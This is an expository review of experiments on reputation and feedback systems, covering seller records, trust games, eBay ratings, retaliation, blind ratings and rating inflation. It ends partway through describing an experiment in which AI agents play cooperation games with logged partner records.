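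In theory, a public record should work very well even if only a minority of sellers are honest. If 37 per cent are honest, the reasoning of Kreps and colleagues implies that a selfish seller with 15 sales ahead should always fill the first 12 orders, to pass for an honest one. But Bolton and Ockenfels report that about 40 per cent of sellers who received an order in the first round of the feedback market failed to ship it. They think many people find it hard to see how much a good record will help them later.

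This impatience helps explain why the information hypothesis failed. In the theory, every seller ships early on, so a newcomer's first customer takes no risk. When many newcomers cheat from the start, someone has to risk being cheated to find out which ones do, and it matters who takes that risk.

### The cost of trying a newcomer

In the feedback market, a buyer who didn't order kept 35 cents. Buyers who ordered from a seller with no previous orders got back 31 cents on average, 4 less than if they hadn't ordered. They got back an average of 40 cents from sellers who had shipped their last order and 17 from sellers who hadn't. A shipped item was worth 50 cents and an unshipped one nothing, so these averages imply that new sellers shipped about 62 per cent of the time, sellers who had shipped their last order about 80 per cent, and sellers who hadn't about 34 per cent.

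A self-interested buyer should therefore leave the trial to someone else, like the strangers in the earlier example who never start trading. But the newcomer has about a 62 per cent chance of shipping, and if that happens, a later buyer can expect to gain 5 cents by ordering. The trial is therefore worth about 3 cents to each later buyer, and two of them together would gain more than the first buyer lost.

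In the partners market, the buyer who takes the risk also gets the information. Buyers there ordered from untried sellers 93 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent in the feedback market. Bolton and colleagues attribute the difference to who benefits from the information. That is probably part of the reason, but untried partners were also more honest. Orders from them returned 40 cents on average, so ordering was profitable even without counting what the buyer learned.

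Buyers in the feedback market ordered from newcomers 77 per cent of the time and from sellers who had just shipped 65 per cent of the time, even though newcomers were riskier. Timing probably explains some of this. Most sellers were newcomers only in the early rounds, before many buyers had lost money, while the figure for sellers who had just shipped also includes the final rounds, when trade collapsed.

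Later work supports the idea that buyers explore more when they can use what they learn. In 2011, Bolton and colleagues found that people with a long-term partner were significantly more willing to test that partner's reputation than people who would meet the partner only once. This held in both a buyer-seller game and a game about a chain store facing competitors. They concluded that sellers' behavior is more predictable than the theory implies, which makes information about it more valuable, but that when partners meet only once, the benefit of that information goes to others.

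*Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* (Pallais, 2014) also provides evidence from a real labour market. Pallais argues that employers hire too few inexperienced workers because the first employer pays to discover a worker's ability and other employers then benefit. To test this, she invited data-entry workers on oDesk, an online freelancing marketplace, to apply for ten-hour jobs. From 3,767 applicants who asked for $3 an hour or less, she hired 952 at random and gave them public evaluations, some more detailed than others. Those she hired did substantially better at finding work afterwards than the other applicants, and the detailed evaluations helped further. Under assumptions she considers plausible, the benefits to the market exceeded the cost of the experiment.

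Ordinary employers and buyers have no reason to pay for those benefits. A marketplace that wants newcomers to get a fair chance may have to pay for the first trial itself or make the newcomer pay, as in Friedman and Resnick's schemes.

### How distrust spreads

Buyers in the feedback market were influenced by their experiences with other sellers as well as by the current seller's record. The percentages below show how often buyers ordered, depending on whether their last order had arrived and whether the current seller had shipped its last order. Bolton and colleagues published these figures as differences from each market's average, and the averages have been added back here.

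| Buyer's own last order | This seller's last order | Strangers | Feedback | Partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrived | Shipped | 43% | 67% | 97% |
| Arrived | Not shipped | 43% | 36% | – |
| Never arrived | Shipped | 29% | 58% | – |
| Never arrived | Not shipped | 27% | 28% | 36% |

Two of the cells for partners are empty because the buyer's last order was also the seller's last order. Among strangers, the seller's conduct made almost no difference, as expected, since buyers couldn't see it. Buyers relied on their own experience instead, ordering about 15 percentage points less often if their last order had never arrived.

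In the feedback market, the seller's record mattered most, changing the buying rate by about 30 points. The buyer's last experience with a different seller had a smaller effect. Buyers who had just been cheated were 9 points less likely to buy from an honest seller, and those whose last purchase had gone well were 7 points more likely to buy from a dishonest one.

This comparison covers only the latest order, and the damage seems to build up. In a regression that includes the buyer's whole history, each past betrayal reduced the buyer's willingness to order. The reduction was about 40 per cent of the gap in willingness between a seller who had just shipped and one who had just cheated, so three betrayals would have a larger effect than that gap. Past orders that had arrived safely did little or nothing to offset the betrayals.

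Sellers in the feedback market thus had less reason to be honest than sellers with a fixed partner. A seller who cheats a stranger gains 20 cents at once and suffers for the bad record, but other sellers lose orders too. A seller who ships helps to keep the buyer willing to order, which benefits the next seller. With a fixed partner, all these gains and losses fall on the seller who caused them.

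With a fixed partner, a seller who had shipped last time got an order 97 per cent of the time, and one who had cheated got an order 36 per cent of the time. An honest sale earns the seller 15 cents and a dishonest one 35. By a rough calculation, always shipping would therefore earn 14.5 cents a round, more than the 12.5 from always cheating. In the feedback market, the rates were 65 and 33 per cent, so cheating would earn more, at 11.6 cents a round compared with 9.8 for shipping.

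The calculation overstates what cheats earn, because buyers also looked at older entries, and a seller who cheated every time would have had fewer orders. In the feedback market, cheating stops paying once the cheat's order rate falls below 28 per cent, which may well have happened. Bolton and colleagues did find that people who shipped more often earned more in total, with a rank correlation of 0.50. But people can only ship if they receive orders, and any order earns the seller money, so part of that correlation would exist even if honesty didn't pay. It seems fairly clear that buyers in the feedback market punished cheating too weakly to make honesty an obvious choice.

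Bolton and colleagues suggest that marketplaces should also publish the market-wide share of orders that sellers ship. A buyer who has just lost money could then see that the loss was unusual. But if cheating is common, the figure will put off other buyers too. The "social history" reports in the earlier trust games carried a similar risk and may have made players in Irvine less generous.

### When buyers can choose their seller

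The participants were all Penn State students, mostly undergraduates, trading for a few cents at a time. The price was fixed, and nobody could post a false rating or change identity. Bolton and colleagues chose these conditions to isolate the effect of the information. They acknowledge that their results overstate how well a system can work when it depends on people volunteering feedback. Their figure of 41 per cent is therefore probably too high for a market where ratings are unreliable or names are easily replaced.

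The experiment may have understated the effect of feedback, because each buyer had to trade with an assigned seller or not at all, whereas real buyers can usually go elsewhere. Bolton, Loebbecke and Ockenfels (2008), in *How Social Reputation Networks Interact with Competition in Anonymous Online Trading*, tested this with 216 new participants, who kept the same role throughout and traded in two markets of 15 rounds each. Some buyers had an assigned seller, as before. In other groups, each buyer could choose between two sellers after seeing their records, and in some of these groups the sellers also set their own prices.

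| Estimated share of the possible gains from trade | Feedback | Partners |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned seller, fixed price | 58% | 79% |
| Choice of two sellers, fixed price | 81% | 87% |
| Choice of two sellers, sellers set prices | 78% | 74% |

When sellers were assigned, trading with a fixed partner again worked much better than feedback, but most of the gap disappeared when buyers could choose between two sellers. In the feedback market, buying rose from about 70 to 90 per cent and shipping from about 75 to 91 per cent. Buyers could now respond to a bad record by going to a competitor, whereas before they could avoid a seller only by giving up the trade. In the partners market, buyers could stay with the same seller, but they switched about a fifth of the time when the price was fixed and about two-fifths of the time when sellers set prices, which made those relationships more like dealings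 between strangers.

The evidence that competition closes the gap between feedback and fixed partners is weaker than the evidence that it helps the feedback market. Each market with a choice of sellers had only 12 buyers, and the statistical tests treated people who traded with one another as independent. The tests could easily have missed a real difference between feedback and fixed partners. The improvement in the feedback market was large, though, and it makes sense that buyers would benefit more from seeing a seller's record when they can choose another seller.

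When sellers could set prices, some with poor records won orders by offering discounts, which could have undone this improvement. In the feedback market, buyers choosing between a better record and a better price took the better record about 72 per cent of the time. Prices settled at an average of 43, where a seller makes only 8 from an honest sale but can still make 35 by cheating. Bolton and colleagues estimate that shipping fell from 91 to 79 per cent as a result, although this drop was only weakly significant. Total gains hardly changed, because buyers could still use the records to avoid many dishonest sellers.

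## Which information about a partner changes what people do

Buyers in the Penn State markets saw either a seller's whole record or nothing, so those results can't show which parts of the record mattered. Other experiments keep the game the same and vary whether players see a partner's latest act, the circumstances of that act, a tally, a rating or a name.

### The last act and its circumstances

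In their 2005 experiment, Bolton and colleagues had 192 students play the helping game for 14 rounds. In each round, one member of a pair could keep a sum of money or give it up so that the other received $1.25. The sum was 25 cents for half the students and 75 cents for the rest. Nobody met the same person twice, and everyone knew when the game would end.

One group of students saw nothing about the person they could help. A second group saw whether that person had given or kept at their last opportunity. A third group also saw what the recipient of that decision had done at the recipient's own last opportunity. The displays showed only these past acts, with no scores or names.

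The cost of giving mattered more than any display. With no information about their partner, people gave 75 per cent of the time when giving cost 25 cents and 19 per cent of the time when it cost 75 cents. Every 75-cent group gave less often than this 25-cent group, whatever information it saw.

When giving cost more, each addition to the display raised giving, and there was only about a 1 per cent probability that the six sessions would rank as they did by chance. When giving cost less, the fullest display again produced the most giving, but showing only the partner's last act didn't raise giving and may have slightly reduced it. The table shows how often people gave, depending on what their partner had last done.

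| Partner's last act | 25 cents, act only | 25 cents, act and circumstances | 75 cents, act only | 75 cents, act and circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 58% | 57% | 30% | 31% |
| Gave | 69% | 90% | 43% | 60% |

In theory, the circumstances matter because they excuse a player who refused to help someone selfish, but people made little allowance for this. At the higher cost, they helped 32 per cent of those who had refused a selfish player and 29 per cent of those who had refused a generous one. The gap was wider at the lower cost, at 75 per cent and 50 per cent respectively, but neither difference was statistically significant.

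The fuller display mainly increased the reward for giving, especially for giving to someone generous. At the higher cost, people helped 66 per cent of partners who had given to a giver and 49 per cent of those who had given to a selfish player. At the lower cost, the figures were 91 and 80 per cent. (Bolton and colleagues pair these four numbers differently in their text, but only this arrangement fits the averages in their table.)

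These rewards were usually smaller than the cost of the gift. A 75-cent gift raised the chance of receiving $1.25 at the next opportunity by 13 points with the shorter display and 29 points with the fuller one, so it was worth about 16 or 36 cents to the giver. A 25-cent gift was worth about 13 or 41 cents, so the smaller gifts seem to have returned more than they cost under the fuller display. This is doubtful, though, because giving declined towards the end, so people met more givers in the early rounds, when everyone was more generous. In every treatment, people who gave more earned less overall, by an average of about 9 cents per gift.

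### Labels, tallies and lists

If circumstances matter but are hard to follow, software could assess them and display only a verdict. Bolton and Ockenfels tested this in the same helping game at the higher cost. Everyone began as a "matcher". Players kept or regained that label by giving to a matcher or refusing a non-matcher. Any other choice made them non-matchers.

In theory, this one-word score should work very well. If everyone gives only to matchers, everyone remains a matcher. A player who refuses to give to a matcher saves 75 cents but loses $1.25 the next time they could receive, while a player who refuses a non-matcher loses nothing.

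In practice, people gave significantly less often when they saw the matcher or non-matcher label than when they saw only a partner's last act. Bolton and Ockenfels conclude that people respond better to reports of recent acts than to reports that judge those acts by a rule. The rule may also have been too harsh. Anyone who helped a non-matcher became one, so a player who helped everybody would often have had the same label as a cheat. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but both count against scores that mix conduct with a judgement about whether it was justified.

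Simple tallies seem to work better. In *Cooperation through image scoring in humans*, Wedekind and Milinski (2000) showed potential givers how many times a recipient had given and kept. Bolton and colleagues report that cooperation emerged in this experiment and that people gave more often to those who had been generous. Seinen and Schram later showed people a partner's last six decisions and added a comparison group that saw nothing. Charness and colleagues report that giving in that experiment was much higher with the information and rose with the number of helpful acts. The same people could meet repeatedly, so direct reciprocity may explain part of the result.

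Charness and colleagues also let first movers in their trust game open a summary of a partner's past choices, a period-by-period list, or both. First movers' behaviour didn't depend on which they opened. Because they chose for themselves, people who wanted the list may have differed from those who wanted the summary, but there is no sign here that the sequence of acts adds anything to a count of them. The "matcher" label probably failed because people couldn't see what it was based on, or because its rule was too harsh, rather than simply because it was short.

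### Trusting and being trustworthy

Charness and colleagues designed that experiment mainly to vary which behaviour the record covered. They had 160 students in Shanghai play 36 rounds in groups of ten, and each student was the first mover in half of the rounds. Some first movers saw no record. Others could see how often their partner had honoured trust as a second mover. A third group could see only how often their partner had trusted others as a first mover.

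| | No record | Record of honouring trust | Record of trusting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First movers who trusted | 24% | 54% | 54% |
| Second movers who honoured trust | 24% | 66% | 28% |
| Pairs that did both | 6% | 36% | 15% |

First movers opened the record about 70 per cent of the time and relied on it heavily. They trusted 95 per cent of partners who had honoured trust more than nine times in ten, and 13 per cent of those who had done so at most four times in ten. When the record showed how often partners had trusted others, the figures were 78 and 23 per cent.

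Surprisingly, a record of trusting others raised trust just as much. Players seem to have been rewarding past trust for its own sake, which is indirect reciprocity. People who had trusted others were much more likely to be trusted themselves, with a correlation of 0.61. The record may also have helped first movers find trustworthy partners early on, but in the second half of the game there was no significant correlation between how often people trusted and how often they honoured trust.

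People with a record of trusting more often also earned more overall, because others then trusted them. Trusting usually lost money in the round itself, since a first mover in this game breaks even only if the partner honours trust seven times in nine.

Each record made the behaviour it displayed more common. Second movers honoured trust much more often when later partners could see whether they had done so, but hardly more often than usual when partners could see only their record as first movers. In this game, the first mover's trust creates all of the joint gain, so total earnings rose even when the second mover kept everything. A market that depends on buyers coming back couldn't rely on higher total earnings alone, and would need to display whether sellers honour trust.

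### How much history to show

The experiment in *Trust and Reputation Building in e-Commerce* (Keser, 2002) used ratings by participants instead of a log of their actions. Students in Montreal played 20 rounds of the 1995 trust game in groups of ten, with changing partners and fixed roles. In two of the three conditions, first movers then rated the second mover as positive, neutral or negative. Later partners saw only the latest rating in one of these conditions, and also a count of all earlier ratings in the other. Keser gives a total of 200 participants, but her session counts imply 320.

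| | No ratings | Latest rating | Latest rating and full count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sent, out of 10 | 3.91 | 5.15 | 6.05 |
| Share of the tripled amount returned | 32% | 46% | 49% |
| First mover's earnings per round | 9.90 | 11.95 | 12.83 |
| Second mover's earnings per round | 17.93 | 18.36 | 19.27 |

The latest rating accounts for more than half of the total increase in the amount sent and most of the increase in the share returned. The extra benefit of the full count was not statistically significant over the whole game, but it was clearer in the middle rounds, after players had built up ratings and before trust collapsed at the end.

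Some of the benefit came before anyone had a rating. In the first round, people sent 5.03 when they knew the game would include a full count and 3.75 when it would have no ratings. They seem to have expected second movers to care about their future reputations.

The ratings mostly benefited the people who read them. First movers earned significantly more in both rating conditions, but second movers did not. With the full count, second movers who finished with a positive overall rating earned 19.29 a round, and those with a negative one earned 18.66. The badly rated players earned more than the well rated ones in seven of the groups and less in four.

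Duffy, Xie and Lee (2011), in *Social Norms, Information and Trust among Strangers*, also found that longer histories work better. Partners in their trust game stayed anonymous, so the experiment tested the effect of records, not identities. Without any record, people trusted and honoured trust only about a third of the time, although in theory the game's payoffs allowed the fear that one betrayal would spread distrust through the whole group to sustain full cooperation.

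When Duffy and colleagues began showing first movers their partner's last action, trust and trustworthiness both rose substantially. Neither changed significantly when another group started with this information and then lost it. Either the information had little effect on people new to the game, or its effect lasted after it was removed. A longer history that also showed how often the partner had honoured trust raised both, whether people had it from the start or only later.

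In another version, first movers had to pay a small fee to see the history. Only about a quarter paid, but trust and trustworthiness were still significantly higher than with no record. Second movers couldn't tell who had paid, so the record gave them reason to behave well even towards the majority who hadn't seen it.

Showing only a partner's last act raised cooperation in Keser's experiment and in one half of this one, but not in the version of the helping game where helping cost little. There are two likely reasons. Three-quarters of people in that version gave anyway, which left less room for improvement. A refusal to help is also less informative because it may be a punishment, whereas a second mover who keeps the money in a trust game has no such excuse.

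### Kindness passed on to someone else

People also respond to how others have treated them, even when their current partner wasn't involved. In the helping game run by Bolton and colleagues, players gave 71 per cent of the time if they had received a gift at their last opportunity, and 33 per cent if they hadn't. Whether the partner had given or kept made about as large a difference. The gap arises partly because these figures combine games where giving was cheap and games where it was expensive. But in the expensive game alone, players with no information about their partner still gave 39 per cent of the time after receiving a gift and 12 per cent after receiving nothing.

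Dufwenberg and co-authors tested this kind of reciprocity in 2001 with a crossed trust game, in which second movers sent money back to someone other than the person who had trusted them. Charness and colleagues report that second movers still reciprocated. Bolton and colleagues count it among the experiments in which people respond to good or bad treatment in much the same way whether it came from their partner or a third party. Greiner and Levati found something similar in 2005 with players arranged in a ring, each of whom could send money to the next. Players sent more when they had received more, and those in rings of three sent more than those in rings of six.

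This behaviour can occur without a score, a record or a name. A display can therefore have indirect effects, because a person who is treated better may go on to treat others better. Researchers who don't include a no-information group could also credit the display with cooperation that would have happened anyway.

### A number instead of a name

Knowing a partner's identity is useful to people who remember their past dealings with that partner. Ignat, Dang and Shalin (2019), in *The influence of trust score on cooperative behavior*, tested whether a numerical score could serve the same purpose. Small groups played a repeated trust game, and the same people played with different information about their partners, including an identity, a trust score or neither. Software, rather than the partner, calculated this pairwise score from the two players' past dealings, using a formula that took account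 of erratic behaviour and betrayals.

Showing the score raised cooperation as much as showing the identity did, both in what first movers sent and in how second movers responded. That makes sense, because the score summarised experience that a player with a good memory could have recalled from the name. It included no reports from third parties, so the result doesn't show that a score can replace them. Ignat and colleagues argue that scores should be more useful in large networks, where people can't remember everyone, but the groups in this study were too small to test that.

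They also tested their score on two older experiments, where it usually predicted behaviour better than a player's average conduct towards everyone did. In the eighth round of one experiment, for example, the score explained 64 per cent of the variation in what second movers did, compared with 42 per cent for the average. But the two measures used different formulas as well as different data, so the comparison doesn't prove that personal experience is more informative than general reputation.

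### What a fixed partner adds

Keeping the same partner has a larger effect than any improvement to the display. This was true of sales in the Penn State markets, and Bolton and Ockenfels report the same pattern in the helping game. People with fixed partners gave far more often than strangers who saw their partner's last act, whether or not those strangers also saw the circumstances of that act.

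Knowing that a partner is the same person as before can matter because it lets a player use past experience and implies that the two may meet again. The experiment by Ignat and colleagues suggests that a displayed number can replace past experience. Players in that experiment dealt with each other repeatedly whatever they saw on the screen, and a number can't give that prospect to strangers who will never meet again.

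A number alone can raise cooperation between people as much as a list of past acts or a name does, provided that it summarises conduct they can understand. There is fairly good evidence that a longer history raises cooperation more than the latest entry alone, but the additional gain is modest in Keser's experiment, which measures it most directly. The order of the acts has not been shown to add anything beyond the count. A continuing relationship raises cooperation more than all of these refinements, at least when people can't choose their partners.

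### When a record decides who gets the sale

That ranking changes when people can choose their partner. In the competition experiment by Bolton and colleagues, which displayed sellers' complete shipping records, having a fixed partner lost most of its advantage once buyers could choose between two sellers. *The Impact of Competition and Reputation Feedback Systems on Internet Trading* (Bolton, Loebbecke and Ockenfels, 2007), an earlier version of the study, explains that sellers shipped more often even though they couldn't see how good the rival's record was.

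Buyers received most of the benefit. Among strangers, their share of the possible gains from trade rose from about 10 per cent to 24 per cent when they could choose a seller, and to about 30 per cent when sellers also set prices. Sellers gained nothing measurable from buyers having a choice and lost money when they had to compete on price.

Personal experience may still have influenced buyers beyond what the record showed. When one seller had the better record and the other the better price, buyers who could return to a previous seller chose the better record about 93 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent among strangers. They also chose a seller with both a worse record and a worse price in 9 per cent of cases, compared with 1 per cent among strangers. Some may have been loyal to a seller they knew, but buyers may also have judged the records differently from the simple measure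 used in the analysis.

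## Ratings that people write about each other

Apart from the ratings in Keser's trust game, the records in these experiments were mostly automatic logs of what people had done. AI agents that score one another would instead be writing judgements, as eBay's customers do. People don't bother to write many such judgements, and those they do write are often motivated by politeness or revenge.

### A market full of praise

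In 1999, the buyer and seller in an eBay sale could each rate the other positive, neutral or negative and add a line of text. Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002), in *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions*, studied sales from February to June of that year. They found that 89 per cent of buyer-seller pairs traded only once in that period. About 18 per cent of sales were between people who had already traded with each other, but most repeat purchases came within a few days.

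In a sample of 36,233 sales, buyers rated the seller 52 per cent of the time and sellers rated the buyer 61 per cent of the time. Purely self-interested traders would leave rating to others, because it takes effort and mainly helps strangers. Resnick and Zeckhauser compare it to waving another driver ahead at a junction, which takes little effort and feels like the right thing to do. Of the ratings buyers left, 99.1 per cent were positive, and the same good manners may discourage complaints.

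The few complaints helped predict later ones. The estimated chance of getting a neutral or negative rating on the next sale was 1.9 per cent for a newcomer, 0.18 per cent for a seller with 100 positive ratings and no complaints, and 0.53 per cent for a seller with 100 positive ratings and three complaints. eBay's headline score, the number of positive ratings minus the number of negative ones, was 100 for the first experienced seller and 97 for the second, although the second was about three times as likely to get a complaint on the next sale.

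These are chances of a reported problem, and real problems may have been much more common. Resnick and Zeckhauser suppose, for illustration, that one sale in ten disappoints the buyer. Only 0.3 per cent of sales drew a negative rating, so about 3 per cent of disappointed buyers would have left one. A seller who cheated on every other sale could then collect roughly 20 positive ratings for each negative. (They put it at 30, which seems to assume that every satisfied buyer leaves a rating.)

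### What an established name was worth

Experienced sellers also tend to write better descriptions and answer questions faster, which makes it hard to tell how much their ratings are worth. To get around this, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, worked with John Swanson, a co-author and postcard dealer with a score above 2,000 and a single negative rating. Swanson put together 200 pairs of similar lots and randomly assigned one lot in each pair to be sold under his established name and the other under one of seven new names.

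Swanson sold 63 per cent of the lots under the established name and 56 per cent under the new ones. Resnick and colleagues estimate that buyers were willing to pay the established seller 8.1 per cent more, or about $1.23 on a typical lot. The estimate is imprecise and only just significant on a one-sided test. Some or all of the premium could have come from loyal customers. Counting each bidder once per lot, people who had rated Swanson before the experiment placed 24 per cent of the bids on lots listed under the established name and 11 per cent of the bids on those listed under the new names.

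The researchers then bought from three of the new sellers and gave each of them one or two negative ratings, complaining that the goods didn't match the description. Over 35 more pairs of lots, these sellers did no measurably worse than new sellers with only positive ratings. Buyers had reason to care about the negative ratings, because earlier complaints predicted later ones. In the 1999 data, among sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings, those with one earlier complaint drew a complaint on 2.5 per cent of all sales, rated or not, compared with 0.7 per cent for those with none.

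The experiment was small and could have missed a modest effect, but Resnick and colleagues think most buyers never saw the negative ratings. eBay displayed the net score beside each listing, and buyers had to click on it to see the negatives. The researchers cite Cabral and Hortaçsu's finding that the share of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began to display percentages in 2003.

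### Why buyers kept quiet

eBay published each rating as soon as somebody submitted it, so a seller could wait for the buyer's rating and respond in kind. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2010), in *Engineering Trust*, studied the effects of this rule after eBay asked for advice on improving its system. Their main data cover 700,000 sales in seven countries in 2006 and 2007.

Buyers and sellers each left ratings in about 70 per cent of sales. Both did so in 64 per cent of sales, compared with the 49 per cent expected if they had decided independently. Sellers rated 87 per cent of buyers who had already rated them and 51 per cent of those who hadn't. Much of this reciprocity came from sellers offering a positive rating and asking for one in return.

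Bad ratings were reciprocal too. When both sides complained, the seller rated second in more than 85 per cent of cases, usually soon after the buyer. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.88 when the seller rated second and 0.35 when the buyer did. If both people were only reacting to a botched sale, the correlation would be similar whoever rated first.

Retaliation also gave sellers something to bargain with, because eBay would withdraw ratings if both sides agreed. The two sides withdrew their ratings in about 27 per cent of cases where the seller had answered a negative rating with another, but in only about 3 per cent of cases where the seller had posted a negative rating first.

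The buyer and seller both complained in less than 1.2 per cent of the sales that both rated. Retaliation may have been rare because buyers took care not to provoke it, so the low figure doesn't show that it was unimportant. When a buyer complained but the seller rated the buyer positively, the buyer had usually waited for the seller to rate first. Other unhappy buyers probably left no rating. Dellarocas and Wood, cited by Bolton and colleagues, took account of missing ratings and estimated that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with about 21 per cent of eBay sales. Yet 67 per cent of the rated users in the eBay data had a perfect record.

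### Taking away the chance to retaliate

A marketplace can make ratings blind by hiding them until both sides have rated or run out of time. It can also make them one-sided by letting only buyers rate. MercadoLivre in Brazil used blind ratings, and 18.7 per cent of its buyers' ratings were complaints, compared with 1.4 per cent on eBay in the United States. Brazil's postal service and trading customs may explain some of the difference.

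RentACoder, a site for hiring programmers, switched from open to blind ratings in April 2005, which allows a comparison within one market. The correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21, so people were responding less to each other's ratings. But the average rating didn't change significantly, and programmers received fewer ratings.

Bolton and colleagues tested whether blind ratings improve trade in an experiment with 192 students in Cologne. In each of 60 rounds, three buyers bid for a seller's item and the winner paid automatically. The seller then chose a quality from 0 to 100 per cent, with each percentage point costing the seller 1 unit of money. If a buyer valued a perfect item at 200 and paid 150, each side gained 50 at full quality, but at zero quality the seller gained 150 and the buyer lost 150.

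Some students used an open system like eBay's, in which either side could wait for the other's rating before giving their own. Others used a blind version. A third group used the open system plus a score from 1 to 5 that only the buyer could give and that the seller couldn't see before rating the buyer.

| | Open | Blind | Open plus buyer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who left a rating | 80% | 68% | 77% |
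| Sellers who left a rating | 60% | 34% | 57% |
| Correlation between the two sides' ordinary ratings | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Increase in realised gains from trade, compared with open | – | 16% | 27% |

Buyers were more critical when sellers couldn't retaliate. In every version they gave high ratings for perfect quality and low ratings for very poor quality, but buyers who received quality between 40 and 99 per cent gave lower ratings in the blind system and on the extra score. Those ratings were also more useful to later buyers, because a seller's blind score was more closely related to the quality of the next item than an open score was, and the extra score added information that the open ratings lacked.

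Sellers responded by delivering better goods. Bolton and colleagues estimate that quality was about 21 percentage points higher in each new system than in the open one, leaving out the last ten rounds, when trade collapsed as it had at Penn State. Prices were higher too. In the new systems, unlike the open one, better quality significantly raised a seller's later profits.

Overall, traders in the open system realised 47 per cent of the possible gains. The extra score increased these gains significantly, but the improvement from blind ratings could have been due to chance. With blind ratings, a trader can no longer leave a kind rating to prompt one in return, which probably explains why so many people stopped rating.

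eBay introduced its own version of the extra score in spring 2007, showing sellers only averages. Some buyers used it to complain discreetly. About 15 per cent of those who gave the lowest scores still left a positive public rating. Sellers retaliated against only 0.4 per cent of these buyers, but against 47 per cent of those who gave equally low scores and a negative public rating. In 2008, eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers anything except positive ratings.

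### Ratings that rise over time

People are reluctant to harm someone's livelihood with a bad rating, even when that person can't retaliate. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) reports that average seller ratings rose over time in all five online marketplaces it studied. An earlier version (2020) describes one of them in detail, a labour market where employers hire people for remote work. The average rating there rose from 3.74 stars at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of contracts with a full five stars rose from 33 to 85 per cent. Ratings were blind, so workers couldn't retaliate with a bad rating.

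More than half of the increase in stars over six years was inflation, meaning that employers gave higher ratings without being more satisfied. Filippas and colleagues estimated this by training a statistical model on early reviews to predict the number of stars from the written comments, then applying it to later ones. The comments became more favourable, so workers may have improved somewhat, but the stars rose much faster. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

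The marketplace also asked employers for a private rating that neither the worker nor future employers would see. Private ratings fell while public ratings of the same jobs rose. Among employers who privately said they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28 per cent publicly gave four stars or more.

After ten months, the marketplace began to publish averages of the private ratings in batches, so that workers generally couldn't tell who had given which score. These ratings started to rise at once, although the written comments hardly changed. Filippas and colleagues conclude that employers didn't want to damage workers' prospects. Fear of retaliation can't easily explain the rise, because employers were still largely anonymous. As average ratings rise, the same low score does a worker more damage, so employers become even less willing to give it, and the average rises further.

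In any marketplace, a rating deters bad work because it affects future business, but that effect also makes a sympathetic rater reluctant to tell the truth.

### Do ratings make people more trusting elsewhere?

Kuwabara's *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?* (2015) tested whether experience with ratings changes how people treat strangers once the ratings are gone. In one experiment, 101 students could spend up to ten points a round to hire someone for a service. Some saw the providers' ratings, some had a contract under which a bad provider would probably be fined, some kept the same provider, and some had no protection. After eight rounds, everyone moved to a market with no protection.

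Students who had used ratings then bought about 1.6 more hours of service per round than students who had never had any protection. Those who had used contracts bought less than the unprotected group, and those with a fixed provider bought about the same. Kuwabara suggests that ratings leave some risk, so people who take that risk come to see themselves as trusting, while a contract gives them no reason to. The experiments didn't measure this directly.

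The evidence on trustworthiness is weaker. When 83 other students acted as providers, those who had been rated gave better service after the ratings disappeared than the unprotected group did at the same point. But their service was no better than the unprotected group's had been at the start, so ratings may only have slowed a decline. In a study of eBay users, people with more positive ratings trusted strangers more and returned more money to them, but only if Kuwabara asked about their ratings before the game.

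Bohnet and Huck found no such increase in general trust, but their participants played with real people, who often betrayed trust even when their records were displayed. The providers in Kuwabara's first experiment were simulated and never cheated. In the Penn State study, where sellers did cheat, a betrayal by one seller made buyers less willing to order from others. Ratings therefore probably raise general trust only where they keep cheating rare, and nobody has established how rare it has to be.

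### What a rating needs

An automatic log records every transaction and applies the same rule to each. Ratings cover every transaction only if people always leave them, and a missing rating can itself be a complaint. Bolton and colleagues cite a field experiment on eBay in which sellers who took an unfair share of the gains received significantly fewer ratings. A marketplace could reveal some of these unspoken complaints by displaying the number of completed sales beside the number of ratings. Software agents could rate every transaction automatically, but that would not make the ratings more accurate.

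Ratings also have to be honest. Blind or one-sided systems remove much of raters' fear of retaliation, but not their sympathy for the person they rate. Publishing only average ratings didn't remove that sympathy either.

Even honest ratings are hard to use if they aren't comparable across raters. A three-star rating meant something different in 2008 than in 2015, and people can also disagree about the scale at the same time. In the 1999 eBay data, 24 buyers gave a neutral rating because an item was damaged or not as described, while 17 gave a negative one for the same kind of problem.

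Finally, a rating has to come from a real transaction. eBay at first let any user rate any other, then required a transaction for negative ratings from February 1999 and for all ratings a year later. The requirement stops casual abuse, but Resnick and colleagues got around it in their postcard experiment by buying from their own sellers through invented accounts. eBay had a genuine record of each sale, even though the buyer and seller were working together. An operator with many AI agents could do the same thing far more cheaply.

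## AI agents shown a partner's record or score

Experimenters can avoid careless or dishonest ratings by having software log what each AI agent does, much as Bolton and colleagues logged their students' sales at Penn State. Tewolde and colleagues tested such logs with AI agents in four games and compared them with three other ways of supporting cooperation, including giving each agent a fixed partner.

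### Six agents and four games

The six agents used models released in 2024 and 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning on and one with it off. The prompts called the moves A0 and A1 so agents couldn't recall a famous strategy by name. Agents gave a percentage for each move, and the software drew a move at random using those percentages.

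One of the games was the prisoner's dilemma. In the public goods game, three players each decide whether to put a point into a pot, which grows by half and is then split equally among all three, so contributors get back only half of their own point. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. Both receive the lower number, but the player who named it gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less, so each player wants to name a number just below the other's.

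The trust game differs from the 1995 version. The first mover has already handed over one of five points and decides whether to hand over the other four. Each point handed over is multiplied by four. The second mover then splits the proceeds equally or keeps them all, without knowing what the first mover decided.

| Points for first mover, second mover | Second mover shares | Second mover keeps |
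|---|---|---|
| First mover hands over the other four | 10, 10 | 0, 20 |
| First mover holds them back | 6, 2 | 4, 4 |

If the second mover shares with probability p, the first mover earns 10p on average by handing over the points and 4 + 2p by holding them back. The first mover therefore earns more on average by handing them over if p is above one half.

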